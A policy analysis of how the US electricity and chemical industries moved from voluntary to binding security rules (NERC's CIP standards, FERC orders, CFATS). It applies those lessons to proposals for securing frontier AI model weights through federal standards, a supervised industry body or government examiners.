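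Tony Jankowski of WE Energies asked whether the standard could still be urgent if so few organisations had to report. The reply was that it would get companies started while NERC wrote a permanent one. Utilities also disagreed about what the permanent standard should look like. In December 2003, NERC answered a complaint from Nebraska's public power district that the proposal borrowed too much from Urgent Action 1200 and was "too prescriptive" (NERC 2003). FERC's staff later criticised the same standard for being too vague.

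### Two renewals without an audit

According to slides by KEMA, companies had to comply substantially by the first quarter of 2004 and fully by the first quarter of 2005. Control areas and reliability coordinators filled in forms to report their own progress. NERC renewed the standard in 2004 and 2005 and ended it on 1 June 2006.

NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2004) for the first renewal ruled out audits and fines. The regional councils would keep each company's answers confidential and send NERC only combined results. A company that admitted breaking the rules would not receive a letter about the violation, although FERC's staff noted that the standard itself set such letters as the penalty.

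NERC planned to use the combined answers to judge whether the industry was "substantially compliant" by early 2005. Even a very high score would have been weak evidence of good security, because companies graded themselves against requirements they could largely interpret as they liked. The chemical industry's Security Code at least required an outsider to confirm that a company had installed the fences and cameras it had promised. But NERC's companies had little reason to lie, since they faced no penalty for admitting a failure.

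### The first eight CIP standards

Hamaker, the managing editor of Public Utilities Fortnightly, reported that NERC expected to approve the permanent rules by November 2005, but they did not replace Urgent Action 1200 until June 2006. NERC sent them to FERC that August, and nobody could enforce them by law until FERC approved them.

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Identifying critical assets and the computers they depend on |
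| CIP-003 | Security management |
| CIP-004 | Identity and criminal record checks, training |
| CIP-005 | Electronic perimeters |
| CIP-006 | Physical protection of the computers |
| CIP-007 | Managing the security of computer systems |
| CIP-008 | Reporting and responding to incidents |
| CIP-009 | Recovery plans |

Urgent Action 1200 already covered most of these subjects. The biggest changes were that the definition no longer excluded control systems and that violations could lead to fines under Section 215. In a talk reported by Control, an industrial automation magazine, a speaker named Ingold explained what this would mean for power stations. Control rooms typically had a shared account called "User 1" that was always logged in, so the records didn't show who had done what. Companies would now have to manage individual accounts, install security updates and plan for incidents. They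 had until 2009 to comply fully and until the end of 2010 to be ready for audits.

FERC's staff and the industry disagreed about whether the rules should cover small companies. The staff suggested covering every company connected to the bulk power system, because a hacker could use a small utility's network to get into a larger one, or attack many small utilities at once. In *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2007), its proposal to approve the rules, FERC reported that NERC and many companies wanted to concentrate on the owners of critical assets instead. The standards FERC approved followed NERC's approach. This kept costs down for small companies, but it made the whole system depend on how companies identified their critical assets.

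### Order 706 and "reasonable business judgment"

FERC approved all eight standards on 18 January 2008 in Order 706, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008). It also ordered NERC to change them, including by removing a phrase that let companies interpret the rules using "reasonable business judgment".

The phrase resembles a principle of company law under which courts rarely second-guess decisions that directors make honestly and with care. That principle suits decisions whose costs fall on shareholders. But in a grid standard, it could also have excused a utility that refused to pay for protection mainly benefiting other companies' customers, and Congress had made the standards binding to prevent such refusals.

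FERC also told NERC to remove exceptions that let companies accept a risk instead of meeting a requirement. It kept an exception for cases where compliance was not technically feasible, since some old control equipment cannot run modern security software, but it wanted NERC to set conditions for using that exception. It also required someone outside each company to review the company's list of critical assets.

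FERC acknowledged that very prescriptive rules would not suit an industry whose computer systems varied so much, but said that vague rules would be hard to enforce and could let companies install protection badly. It also warned against setting binding standards at the "lowest common denominator" that every voter could accept.

### How companies decided that little was critical

Under CIP-002, a company used its own method of assessing risk to list its critical assets, such as power stations and substations. It then listed the computers those assets needed. The other seven standards mainly protected the computers on this second list, so a company that listed nothing had very little more to do. Honest companies took on more work and a greater risk of fines than those that underestimated their own importance.

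NERC surveyed companies about their lists for the second half of 2008. The results appear in a letter to the industry by NERC's chief security officer, Assante (2009), in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*:

| Companies | Share reporting at least one |
|---|---|
| All that responded: critical asset | 31 per cent |
| All that responded: critical cyber asset | 23 per cent |
| Generation owners and operators: critical asset | 29 per cent |
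| Transmission owners: critical asset | under 63 per cent |

The overall figures did not surprise Michael Assante, because most small companies own nothing that matters much to the wider grid. He was more concerned about the owners of power stations and transmission lines. More than a third of transmission owners had reported that none of their equipment was critical.

FERC (2009) cautioned that the survey gave small and large companies the same weight. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 generation companies, and the 29 that reported a critical asset own 20 power stations each, while the other 71 own one each. The 29 companies then own 580 of the 651 power stations, or 89 per cent. But if each listed only one station, the lists would cover 4 per cent. The survey could not show which figure was closer to the truth, though FERC still called the gap serious.

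Some companies may have left assets off to save money, but Assante suggested another explanation. Grid engineers were used to applying the N-1 criterion, under which few assets look critical on their own. But a hacker can attack many assets at once through the same flaw in their software. If the grid has 600 megawatts in reserve, it can cope with the loss of one 500-megawatt power station but not two. Each owner could honestly conclude that their station was not critical, and both would be wrong if one attack could disable the two stations together.

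Assante added that an attacker might misuse equipment as well as disable it. He asked companies to start by assuming that every asset was critical and then rule out those that were not, rather than start with an empty list and add to it, as many seemed to have done.

### Fixed criteria

NERC eventually stopped letting companies decide for themselves which of their assets were critical. In April 2012, in *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012), FERC approved 17 uniform criteria for identifying them. Under one criterion, power stations with at least 1,500 megawatts of capacity at a single site would count as critical.

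A fixed threshold like this is easy to audit, but it misses combinations of smaller plants, such as the two in the example above. Version 5, which FERC approved in November 2013, partly addressed this by sorting systems into high, medium and low impact and requiring some protection for all of them. This was closer to what FERC's staff had suggested for small companies in 2006.

Version 5 contained another potential loophole. In 17 requirements, NERC had added wording about companies identifying, assessing and correcting their own shortcomings. This left it unclear whether a company that was correcting a problem had broken the rule, and FERC ordered NERC to remove the wording.

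Companies never had to follow version 4, because version 5 replaced it before it took effect. The fixed criteria became binding in July 2016, more than seven years after Assante's letter.

### The Aurora test and the Metcalf attack

In March 2007, while FERC was still considering the first CIP standards, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory ran a test called Aurora, in which they destroyed a large diesel generator by remotely opening and closing the circuit breakers that connected it to the grid. The generator was out of step with the grid each time the breakers closed, which put it under sudden strain. NERC had already written the eight standards by then, but the test made the earlier exclusion of control systems and relays look very hard to justify. A utility can restart a hacked computer within hours but may need many months to replace a large generator.

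On 16 April 2013, attackers cut telephone cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California, and then fired rifles at its transformers, disabling 17 of them. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, avoided a major blackout by rerouting power. The CIP standards of the time offered little protection against such an attack because their physical security rules were about guarding computers.

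In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a physical security standard, and FERC approved the result that November. Transmission owners must identify which of their substations could cause a cascading failure if attackers disabled them. They must then assess the threats to those sites and write a security plan. Outsiders review the list, the assessment and the plan. This review is much fuller than the check required by the chemical industry's 2002 code, and it avoids the worst problem with the early CIP standards, which let companies decide alone what was critical. However, a company can reject a reviewer's advice if it documents its reasons, and the standard covers only a small share of substations.

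### Penalties

In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty, then its largest for cybersecurity, against a company it did not name. The case covered 127 violations of the CIP standards, an average of about $79,000 each, which is far below the legal maximum of more than $1 million a day. The $10 million total was about 250 times the sum of all the chemical security fines that GAO counted up to 2018.

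Audits can miss some failures, as a smaller case shows. An outside security researcher found data online that seemed to belong to a utility (NERC, 2019). The case involved one of the utility's contractors. The utility reported two violations of the rules on protecting information, which NERC rated as a serious risk, and the penalty was $2.7 million. The rules had not kept the data safe, but the penalty gave the utility a strong financial reason to supervise its contractors better.

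NERC keeps companies' names secret in such cases so that attackers do not learn which companies to target. As under the voluntary rules, the secrecy also shields companies from public pressure to improve.

### The orders of 2025 and 2026

The early standards concentrated on keeping intruders outside a network's perimeter. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (Order 907, 2025), FERC approved a standard that requires companies to monitor activity inside their networks too, so that they have a chance of noticing intruders who have already got in.

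On 18 September 2025 FERC (2025) announced a set of unanimous decisions on grid security. One was Order 912, *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards Revisions* (2025), which gave NERC 18 months, until March 2027, to submit new or revised standards that close gaps in the rules on equipment and software from outside suppliers. Companies will need more time after that to comply.

On 19 March 2026 FERC approved 11 revised CIP standards in Order 919, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). Virtualisation lets one physical machine do the work of several separate computers, which fits badly with rules written for individual devices. FERC was concerned that the phrase "per system capability" created an exception companies could apply without asking anyone. The phrase "reasonable business judgment" had raised the same kind of problem 18 years earlier. Companies that help write the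 rules have good reasons to want flexibility, and FERC has repeatedly had to check that it does not make a rule unenforceable.

Other changes to the CIP standards are taking effect gradually, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that check compliance. A revised standard on security management took effect on 1 April 2026, and one on communications between control centres on 1 July. The standard on monitoring inside networks takes effect on 1 October 2028.

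### Security or paperwork

A common complaint about the CIP standards is that they make companies spend time proving compliance instead of improving security. Ingold's main advice to power stations in 2007 was to "document it, document it, document it".

Cloud computing illustrates the problem. According to an article on Energy Central, a power industry website, utilities keep their more important systems out of the cloud even though the standards do not forbid it. An auditor may want evidence that a company has updated and correctly configured each device, which a cloud provider cannot supply because it runs its customers' software on shared machines. Some utilities may therefore be avoiding services that would be safer than their own, though others may have good reasons to keep grid controls off shared machines.

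Unclear definitions also take up time. Alrich recalls in *Back to the "Definitions Wars"?* that companies preparing for version 5 found that NERC had not defined "programmable" or "routable". Whether a device was programmable determined whether the rules treated it as a computer. The drafters had defined as few terms as possible, partly because a new definition could require its own industry vote.

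But some of the paperwork does serve security. If a company forgets to list a computer, it will probably also forget to update it. FERC audited several companies in 2023, and *CIP Compliance Monitoring Updates*, a slide presentation for the industry, summarises the lessons. One was to identify and categorise every relevant system. Companies apparently still had trouble with this problem, which Assante had raised in 2009, even with fixed criteria to guide them. Another was to report cyber incidents and attempted break-ins to the industry's information-sharing centre, which can warn other utilities. These lessons don't support the view that auditors care only about trivial mistakes.

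The complaint that the rules lag behind the threats is better supported:

| Rule | What prompted it | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent Action 1200 | Slammer worm, January 2003 | August 2003 | 7 months |
| Fixed criteria for critical systems | NERC's letter, April 2009 | July 2016 | 7 years 3 months |
| Physical security standard | Metcalf attack, April 2013 | October 2015 | 2 years 6 months |
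| Monitoring inside networks | FERC's order to NERC, January 2023 | October 2028 | 5 years 9 months |

The temporary standard of 2003 was adopted fastest and was the only voluntary one, and companies accepted it partly because nobody would audit or fine them. Binding rules take longer because companies have more at stake in the wording and need time to buy and install equipment. NERC can move faster when FERC sets a short deadline, as it did for the physical security standard. But even a two-year process will always lag behind hackers, who can change their methods in days.

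Defenders of the standards reply that they are meant to set minimum requirements. Noble asked for a "minimum threshold" in 2003, and basic measures can stop attacks that nobody foresaw in detail. The experts who studied Slammer thought the draft standard's ordinary precautions would have prevented at least one of the two incidents, although these experts were on Noble's side of the argument. Minimum requirements are also particularly useful on a shared grid, where one badly protected company can endanger the rest.

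Minimum standards do not give companies a reason to exceed them, and companies may not know what more to do. In *Testimony of Michael J. Assante* (2009), Assante told Congress that defence and intelligence agencies kept much of their threat information classified, putting the grid at significant risk. A utility could therefore meet every standard without knowing which of its systems a foreign government was trying to enter.

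## Why both industries asked for binding rules

By 1999 most of the electricity industry wanted Congress to make reliability standards binding, and in 2003 the ACC began asking for a federal chemical security law. Both laws would subject the industries' own companies to inspections and fines. There are at least six possible reasons for supporting them anyway, and a company could have had several at once.

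### Some companies paid for security and others did not

A company that pays for security has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, so it gains if a law makes both of them pay. Senator Collins raised this with Durbin at her committee's hearing on 13 July 2005. Durbin said the cost was "certainly a consideration" and that members wanted a level playing field, but that their main aim was to have the whole sector protected.

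Security cost small companies more in proportion to their size. Barmasse (2005) testified for the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association (SOCMA). About 90 per cent of its members were small businesses. His own company, ISOCHEM, had 93 employees and annual sales of about $25 million. Since September 2001 it had spent more than $750,000 on security, including fences, guards and the closure of a local road, or about 3 per cent of a year's sales. The $2 billion that ACC members had spent was about 0.4 per cent of the chemical industry's annual sales of $460 billion. Even if ACC members accounted for only half of those sales, the share would be under 1 per cent.

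Large companies might therefore have wanted a law because it would hurt smaller ones. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from an increase in its own costs if its competitors' costs rise more. Suppose a new rule adds 1 cent a pound to a large company's costs and 4 cents a pound to its small rivals' costs. If the rivals raise their prices by 4 cents, the large company can do the same and earn an extra 3 cents a pound.

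There is little evidence that the ACC wanted binding rules in order to burden its members' competitors. It asked for lighter rules at lower-risk sites, and many of the sites outside its code were farm suppliers and waterworks, which did not compete with its members. SOCMA also supported new powers for the Department of Homeland Security. But Barmasse doubted that the sites lagging behind mattered much because he thought they were mostly small users of chemicals and unattractive targets. If he was right, ACC members were not losing many sales to them either.

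On the grid, a company that followed the rules could lose sales directly. Thomas (2001), in *NERC's plan to set electric grid standards raises questions*, cites an industry estimate that power transactions between regions rose from 25,000 in 1995 to 2 million in 2000. This gave companies many more chances to profit by overloading a line. NERC's spokeswoman, Ellen Vancko, said people had "an economic incentive not to follow the rules". NERC had a reason to stress the problem because a law would give it more authority, but its contracts could not bind companies that refused to sign.

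### One company's failure could harm the others

Grid companies also depended on one another physically, as Cook (2001) reminded senators on NERC's behalf. In August 2003, utilities hundreds of miles from Ohio lost power because FirstEnergy had not cut back its trees.

This explains why utilities cared how their neighbours behaved, but it does not fully explain why they wanted a law. NERC has used the same fact to defend self-regulation. Macey and colleagues quote its former president, Rick Sergel, as saying that the system was "only as strong as its weakest link" and that every owner therefore wanted its neighbours to put reliability first. A law becomes necessary only if utilities cannot make a careless neighbour improve. Companies had ignored the same advice after repeated blackouts, which is good evidence that other utilities could not make them improve.

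Chemical companies were linked by a shared reputation rather than a physical network like the grid. Macey and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where Joseph Rees, who studied the industry, called plant operators "hostages of each other" because one terrible accident could ruin them all. Nash explains that chemical makers were in a similar position because they sold mostly to other manufacturers, so the public heard about their accidents but rarely noticed the benefits of their products. In industry polls, many Americans said they would be better off without a chemical industry. By contrast, patients could see the benefits of medicines for themselves, and drug companies had no plans for an industry code even though a 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 American deaths a year to side effects.

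Nash, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, adds that the largest companies have the most to lose from a bad collective reputation and can best afford to design a code. This may be why the ACC, which represented large companies, pushed harder for a law than the associations for smaller companies and refiners. Durbin did not mention the industry's reputation in his written testimony, but that is weak evidence either way, because a lobbyist would have had little reason to tell senators that his members worried about their image.

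### One federal rule would replace many state rules

Like the ACC, other associations wanted one federal rule instead of many state ones. Barmasse, whose plant was in New York, feared having to follow state and federal programmes that were "totally different". Slaughter (2005), president of the National Petrochemical and Refiners Association, wanted the new law to override other federal agencies' programmes as well as the states'.

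Existing state and local rules put little burden on ACC members. According to Durbin (2005), Maryland's law mirrored the ACC's own code, and Baltimore let companies follow the code as an alternative way to comply. The ACC had more reason to worry about what other states might do, especially after New Jersey made some companies review safer technology.

In December 2007 Congress expressly allowed states to set stricter chemical security rules. The ACC preferred a single rule but continued to support CFATS.

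Common rules also made engineering sense for the grid, because a region that opted out of a standard could endanger its neighbours. Thomas reports that in March 2001 utility commissions from Delaware, Maryland, Pennsylvania and Washington, DC, wanted a way to opt out of any NERC standard that a state commission or members of a regional council thought unsuitable for their region. Vancko said local bodies could go beyond NERC's standards as long as they did not contradict them. Chemical plants in New Jersey and Texas had no comparable physical link, so different security rules in the two states did not pose the same danger.

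### Companies that asked early could shape the law

An industry that expects regulation can try to prevent it or influence its content. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled the first strategy in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies voluntarily do just enough that campaigners no longer find it worthwhile to fight for a law. The founding of NERC in 1968 fits this model well, because Congress was then considering a reliability bill.

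The second strategy can lead to what economists call regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation, and it is designed and run mainly for their benefit. If that happened here, the industries would probably have started asking for a law when one already looked likely, and got most of what they wanted.

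The timing fits, since the ACC dates its campaign to 2003, after Corzine's tougher bill had cleared a Senate committee. NERC's position also changed as the threat grew. In 1991, according to Macey and colleagues, NERC's president wrote to members of Congress and their staff expressing concern about proposals to make FERC responsible for reliability. He proposed an amendment that would have left oversight to NERC and its regional councils, but Congress did not include it in the 1992 energy law. By 1999, NERC was supporting a bill that would put FERC above it.

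Both industries also got much of what they asked for. Congress adopted the grid industry's text almost word for word, and the American Chemistry Council later said it had made sure the chemical law took account of "the importance of protecting the business of chemistry".

Stigler's theory fits the drafting of these laws better than it fits their later history. A task force appointed by the Department of Energy had also recommended audited self-regulation for the grid, so industry pressure was not the only reason Congress chose it. FERC can approve a standard only if it is fair, in the public interest and "not unduly discriminatory or preferential", though it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. FERC has also repeatedly made NERC remove loopholes, which a captured regulator would have had little reason to do.

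### The government could provide what companies could not

NERC needed legal power over companies that would not cooperate. Until January 1997, NERC's regional councils only had to make their "best efforts" to follow its policies, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Frontlines* (1997). NERC's board then made compliance compulsory but could not give NERC the power to fine anyone.

Chemical companies wanted information as well as enforcement. The ACC ran a centre that passed security warnings between the government and almost 600 participants. Briefings took place only twice a year, and Durbin asked for regular ones where company security officials with clearances could discuss classified threats with government analysts. Slaughter wanted companies to be able to check staff against government databases, as banks could, and the government to say what should disqualify a worker.

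The government could also vouch for companies' security, which their own association could not do. Senator Lieberman pointed out that the ACC's outside verifiers did not judge whether a site's security was good enough. Durbin agreed and said the ACC wanted a government role partly to confirm that companies' measures met a national standard.

But the government could have provided information without regulating anyone, and Slaughter thought regulation might make this harder. His members already exchanged threat information with the Department of Homeland Security, and he feared that both sides would share less once the department could punish his members. The need to control companies that refuse to cooperate, rather than the need for information, explains why companies would accept fines. Such control was much more important on the grid.

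### Utilities could pass the cost on to customers

Monopoly utilities could recover their reliability spending from customers and earn a return on the equipment they bought, so a binding standard could increase their profits by giving them a reason to invest more. Independent power producers had no guarantee of recovering the money or earning a return. If they spent more on reliability, they had to charge more for their power and might sell less.

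Cost recovery better explains why voluntary rules lasted until competition arrived than why the power industry asked for binding ones. If it were the main motive for seeking binding rules, utilities should have supported a law when they could most easily recover their costs, and independent producers should have opposed one. But utilities opposed the 1967 bill when they were still protected monopolies, and in 2001 the independent producers' association told Thomas that it preferred legislation to NERC's contracts.

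Chemical companies had no guaranteed customers. At the July 2005 hearing, Senator Voinovich warned that security costs could put them at a competitive disadvantage when high natural gas prices were already hurting them. The ACC asked for a law anyway, so an industry could want regulation without guaranteed cost recovery.

### Who objected, and why

The refiners were the least enthusiastic of the three industry associations at the hearing. Slaughter wrote that they did not oppose "reasonable" regulation, but added, "we do not advocate legislation". They had less to gain than the ACC, since the Coast Guard already regulated most of the country's nearly 150 refineries and 200 petrochemical plants. Slaughter also argued that concerns about competition "run both ways". If the law made everyone match the biggest companies' security, smaller owners might have to close plants that did not need such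 expensive protection. Nobody had built a new American refinery since 1976, so he thought the country needed to keep all the ones it had.

SOCMA supported a law but worried about how it would work for small plants. Many of its members made chemicals in batches and changed products from week to week, which also changed the danger at their sites. SOCMA wanted special help for small companies, and it wanted plants to keep their security plans on site and show them to the department on request. Congress instead had the department review every plan. SOCMA's approach would have kept the plans out of the system that hackers entered in January 2024, but it would have made sites harder to compare.

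Some of the strongest objections in the power industry came from the mid-Atlantic region. Thomas reports that in 2001 the region's reliability council and its grid operator, PJM, questioned NERC's plan to enforce standards by contract. The two were not independent of each other, because a PJM vice-president was also secretary of the council's board. The Southeast's council reportedly voted against the plan.

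PJM and NERC handled overloaded power lines differently. NERC's procedure was to cut some of the power sales scheduled across the line. Independent generators and traders complained that utilities could use this to favour their own sales. PJM had companies bid to use the line, and the highest bidder's power went through. PJM's members wanted to know which rule would apply if NERC's conflicted with one that FERC had already approved. Craig Glazer of PJM warned that NERC could become a "regulatory agency that doesn't have accountability".

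These critics accepted binding rules in principle. PJM's president, Harris (2001), wanted FERC to have authority over reliability for every company in the market, including federal agencies and cooperatives, but he wanted it to oversee reliability and markets together. He thought California had made a mistake by separating its power exchange from the body that ran its grid. PJM was defending its own way of doing business, but it was right that an apparent safety measure can also keep out a competitor, which is how Salop and Scheffman's theory would apply to the grid.

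NERC had already replaced its 47-member board, which included transmission owners, with an independent board of ten. The law later addressed more of these concerns by putting NERC under FERC's oversight and forbidding undue discrimination.

Environmentalists and unions thought the chemical industry was asking for too little. EHS Today's *At Senate Hearing Chemical Industry Supports Security Rules* reports that the United Steelworkers and the campaign group Environmental Defense supported federal regulation but wanted it to require safer technology. Gerald Poje, a former member of the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, agreed with them. Andress (2005), who testified for Environmental Defense, said a major release at any of roughly 2,500 to 2,800 sites could put more than 10,000 people at risk of injury or death.

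The chemical law does not seem to have fully addressed this danger. In 2013 the department rated about 4,400 sites as high-risk, but about 90 per cent of the sites it had ranked were listed because their chemicals could be stolen. If that share held for all 4,400, only about 440 were listed because of a possible release or sabotage. Andress's figure isn't directly comparable, because it counted everyone in a circle around each site, and some companies had since reduced their chemical stocks. But the law also exempted water works and ports, which had many of the sites that worried her.

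### Whether companies wanted regulation or only this version of it

The chemical associations' requests in July 2005 show what kind of law they were willing to accept:

| | ACC | SOCMA | Refiners | Section 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New federal powers | Asked for inspections and enforcement | Supported new powers | Did not ask for them, but accepted that a regulator might close a plant | Inspections, fines and closure |
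| Credit for earlier security work | Wanted | Wanted | Wanted | Allowed |
| Federal law overriding state rules | Wanted one national programme | Wanted | Wanted | Not mentioned |
| Requirement to use safer technology | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Not allowed |

All three could accept a regulator with the power to shut them down, but none wanted it to dictate how they made chemicals. Collins asked whether the department should be able to order a process change if a site's own assessment showed a problem. Durbin had "strong concerns", and Barmasse said this was outside the department's expertise. In a statement carried by SecurityInfoWatch, the refiners, who had not asked for a law, praised Section 550 because it let each site choose its own measures. In later testimony quoted by Security Magazine, they said they would "strongly oppose" any provisions on safer technology.

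Like the chemical industry, the electricity industry wanted the government to enforce rules without taking over technical decisions. It accepted large fines and federal oversight, but wanted its own experts to keep writing the standards.

Companies may have had this preference for reasons other than self-interest, since safer technology was difficult to regulate and some independent experts also opposed requiring it. A company's support for a rule would be better evidence of public spirit if the rule cost that company more than its competitors and no stricter law was likely. Support given only under threat of a stricter law, or only for rules that hurt competitors more, would suggest self-interest. Most of what companies did before 2006 fits either explanation, because a law that made careless sites improve would have helped both the public and the companies that had already paid for security.

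The chemical industry's behaviour since 2023 reveals more about its motives. CFATS has expired and a stricter federal law is unlikely, so the associations no longer need to head one off. Yet the ACC and the chemical distributors' association have campaigned to bring the rules back, even though this would mean a return to inspections. Jahn (2025), in *America Can't Afford Chemical Security Gaps*, argues that private programmes cannot replace CFATS, even though he is president of the ACC, which runs the best-known one.

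The campaign still has practical benefits for ACC members. Their own code binds them whether or not Congress acts, while companies outside it now have no equivalent federal obligation. On its campaign page, the ACC also stresses services that members have lost, such as checks against the government's terrorist database and help with cyber threats. The ACC could ask for those services alone, on a voluntary basis, as GAO recommended in 2026 for the database checks, but it has asked for the whole programme, including inspections.

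ACC members also know CFATS well, have already paid to comply with it, and can make their own technical decisions under it. A bill that restored CFATS but also let officials order safer processes would be a harder test of the ACC's support for binding rules, because the ACC would have to decide whether to accept a power it has opposed since 2002 to get back the rules it wants.

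## What the two histories suggest for frontier AI security

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. Most of these companies protect their weights under rules they wrote themselves, as chemical makers did with their plants in 2002, though some laws now apply too.

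### The rules in December 2026

Several developers have published frameworks that promise stronger security as their models become more dangerous. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic tightened its protections because it could not rule out that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that companies' frameworks differ in how they test models, when they require more security and which measures they then use.

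The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, promotes good practice among its members. Mark Thomas notes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) that every major developer except xAI belonged to it in April 2026. But no law requires membership or gives the forum power over its members.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the law sets no minimum level of protection and requires no outside audit. Three states had passed laws on safety frameworks by August, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI complains that these laws do not guarantee adequate frameworks.

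The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most powerful models and the equipment they run on. The European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since 2 August 2026, The Next Web reported that month. An "adequate" standard may be hard to enforce, as NERC's rules on operator training were before 2005.

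No US federal law sets a general security standard for frontier developers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that a White House order of early June 2026 relies on voluntary checks before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. Developers can sell models to federal agencies through approved cloud services without applying all of those services' controls to the systems where they build the models.

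| | Binding? | Who checks? | Covers theft of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Not by themselves | Mostly the company | Often, but measures differ |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | No regulator | Promotes secure practices |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | State attorney general can sue | Company must describe its protections |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market | European Commission | Yes, through the cybersecurity duty |
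| US federal measures | No general security standard | CAISI, by agreement | No general requirement |

### RAND's comparison with other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in chemicals, electricity, nuclear power, health care, payment cards and government contracting. They count seven sets of rules, although their list of cases has eight entries. Between January and March 2025, they also held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, but spoke to few current employees of AI companies.

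The study found that security rules work best with a capable body in charge, clear requirements, independent checks and a way to enforce the rules. The evidence on checks is especially relevant to AI. Health regulators at first relied on organisations to assess themselves, but when officials audited a sample, they found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. In 2019 auditors found similar failures among defence contractors who had vouched for their own cybersecurity. Outside checks can fail too. Researchers found that some scanners used to certify payment-card security missed known weaknesses.

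These cases show that companies' reports about themselves can be too favourable, but not how many attacks the rules prevented. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to say which approach produced the best security. Their ratings of four options for AI are therefore informed judgements:

| Option | Who takes part | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal standards with inspections | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
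| Approval for federal use | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Volunteers | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Volunteers | Low | Low |

The study does not recommend one over the others. It says the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers expect the models to become and whether they think market pressure is enough.

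The first option closely resembles CFATS. The regulator would sort developers into tiers, review the security plans of those in the higher tiers and inspect the companies. The top tier would cover models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. This would avoid a flaw in the early grid cybersecurity rules, which let companies decide for themselves which of their assets were critical.

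Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million for each day a company left the problem unfixed. A 30-day failure could cost $160 million. But the study also suggests capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent, which would limit fines to $100 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

### A supervised industry body

Thomas wants Congress to create an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, much as FERC supervises NERC under Section 215. Thomas's follow-up article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), reports that Google proposed a similar body in June 2026. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for one that would start work before the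 end of the year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also reportedly helped develop a plan for one under the SEC.

Thomas argues that competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage, because spending longer on safety delays their models and may lose them customers. His main example is Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and said unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". Compulsory membership would put every developer under the same rules. This argument is stronger for safety testing than for protecting weights, because a company that loses its weights may also lose its lead over rivals.

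Most of the board would be independent of the industry. The body could pay engineers about $1 million a year, far more than a government agency normally can, with money from a charge on companies that supply computing power. Thomas also wants its supervisor to have more power than FERC. The supervisor could set a deadline and write the rule itself if the industry's response was inadequate, much as the SEC can change FINRA's rules. The grid's history supports this, since FERC has repeatedly had to send standards back to NERC to close loopholes.

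The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that such a body would gradually become a government regulator. The US Constitution bars Congress from letting a private body punish companies without government supervision, which brings the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. In 1975 Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers over the securities industry's own regulators. More recently, an appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the case.

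Cato would instead create several smaller bodies, each under an existing agency. A cybersecurity body might answer to CISA, and a body for biological risks might answer to the health department. The government would keep the power to impose penalties or block a model.

NERC's experience supports only part of this objection. NERC still drafts the grid's standards after two decades under FERC, so supervision has not made it redundant, but some of those standards have taken years. Cato's alternative also suits testing models better than protecting their weights. A thief who copies a model gets both its biological and hacking abilities, so one inspector would need to examine the whole network that protects it.

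### Government examiners and the charge of capture

ARI would have the government set minimum standards and use its own examiners to check compliance. The rules would cover companies that had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Private inspectors could later take over some of the work. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. CFATS shows the danger of such a deadline, since one senator's objection was enough to stop its renewal in 2023.

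ARI's plan covers five risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation, and models acting outside human control. It does not cover theft of model weights. Thomas's plan and a blueprint that OpenAI published in June also concentrate on what models can do. A developer's model could pass every test of its behaviour even if the developer guarded the weights badly. Federal laws had a similar gap before CFATS, when they required chemical plants to plan for accidental releases but not for attacks.

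OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and the company could release it if the evaluation missed a deadline. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state rules on the same risks. Khan warns that this could leave a gap if Congress displaces working state laws before CAISI has the methods and staff to replace them. The CFATS backlog suggests the gap could last years.

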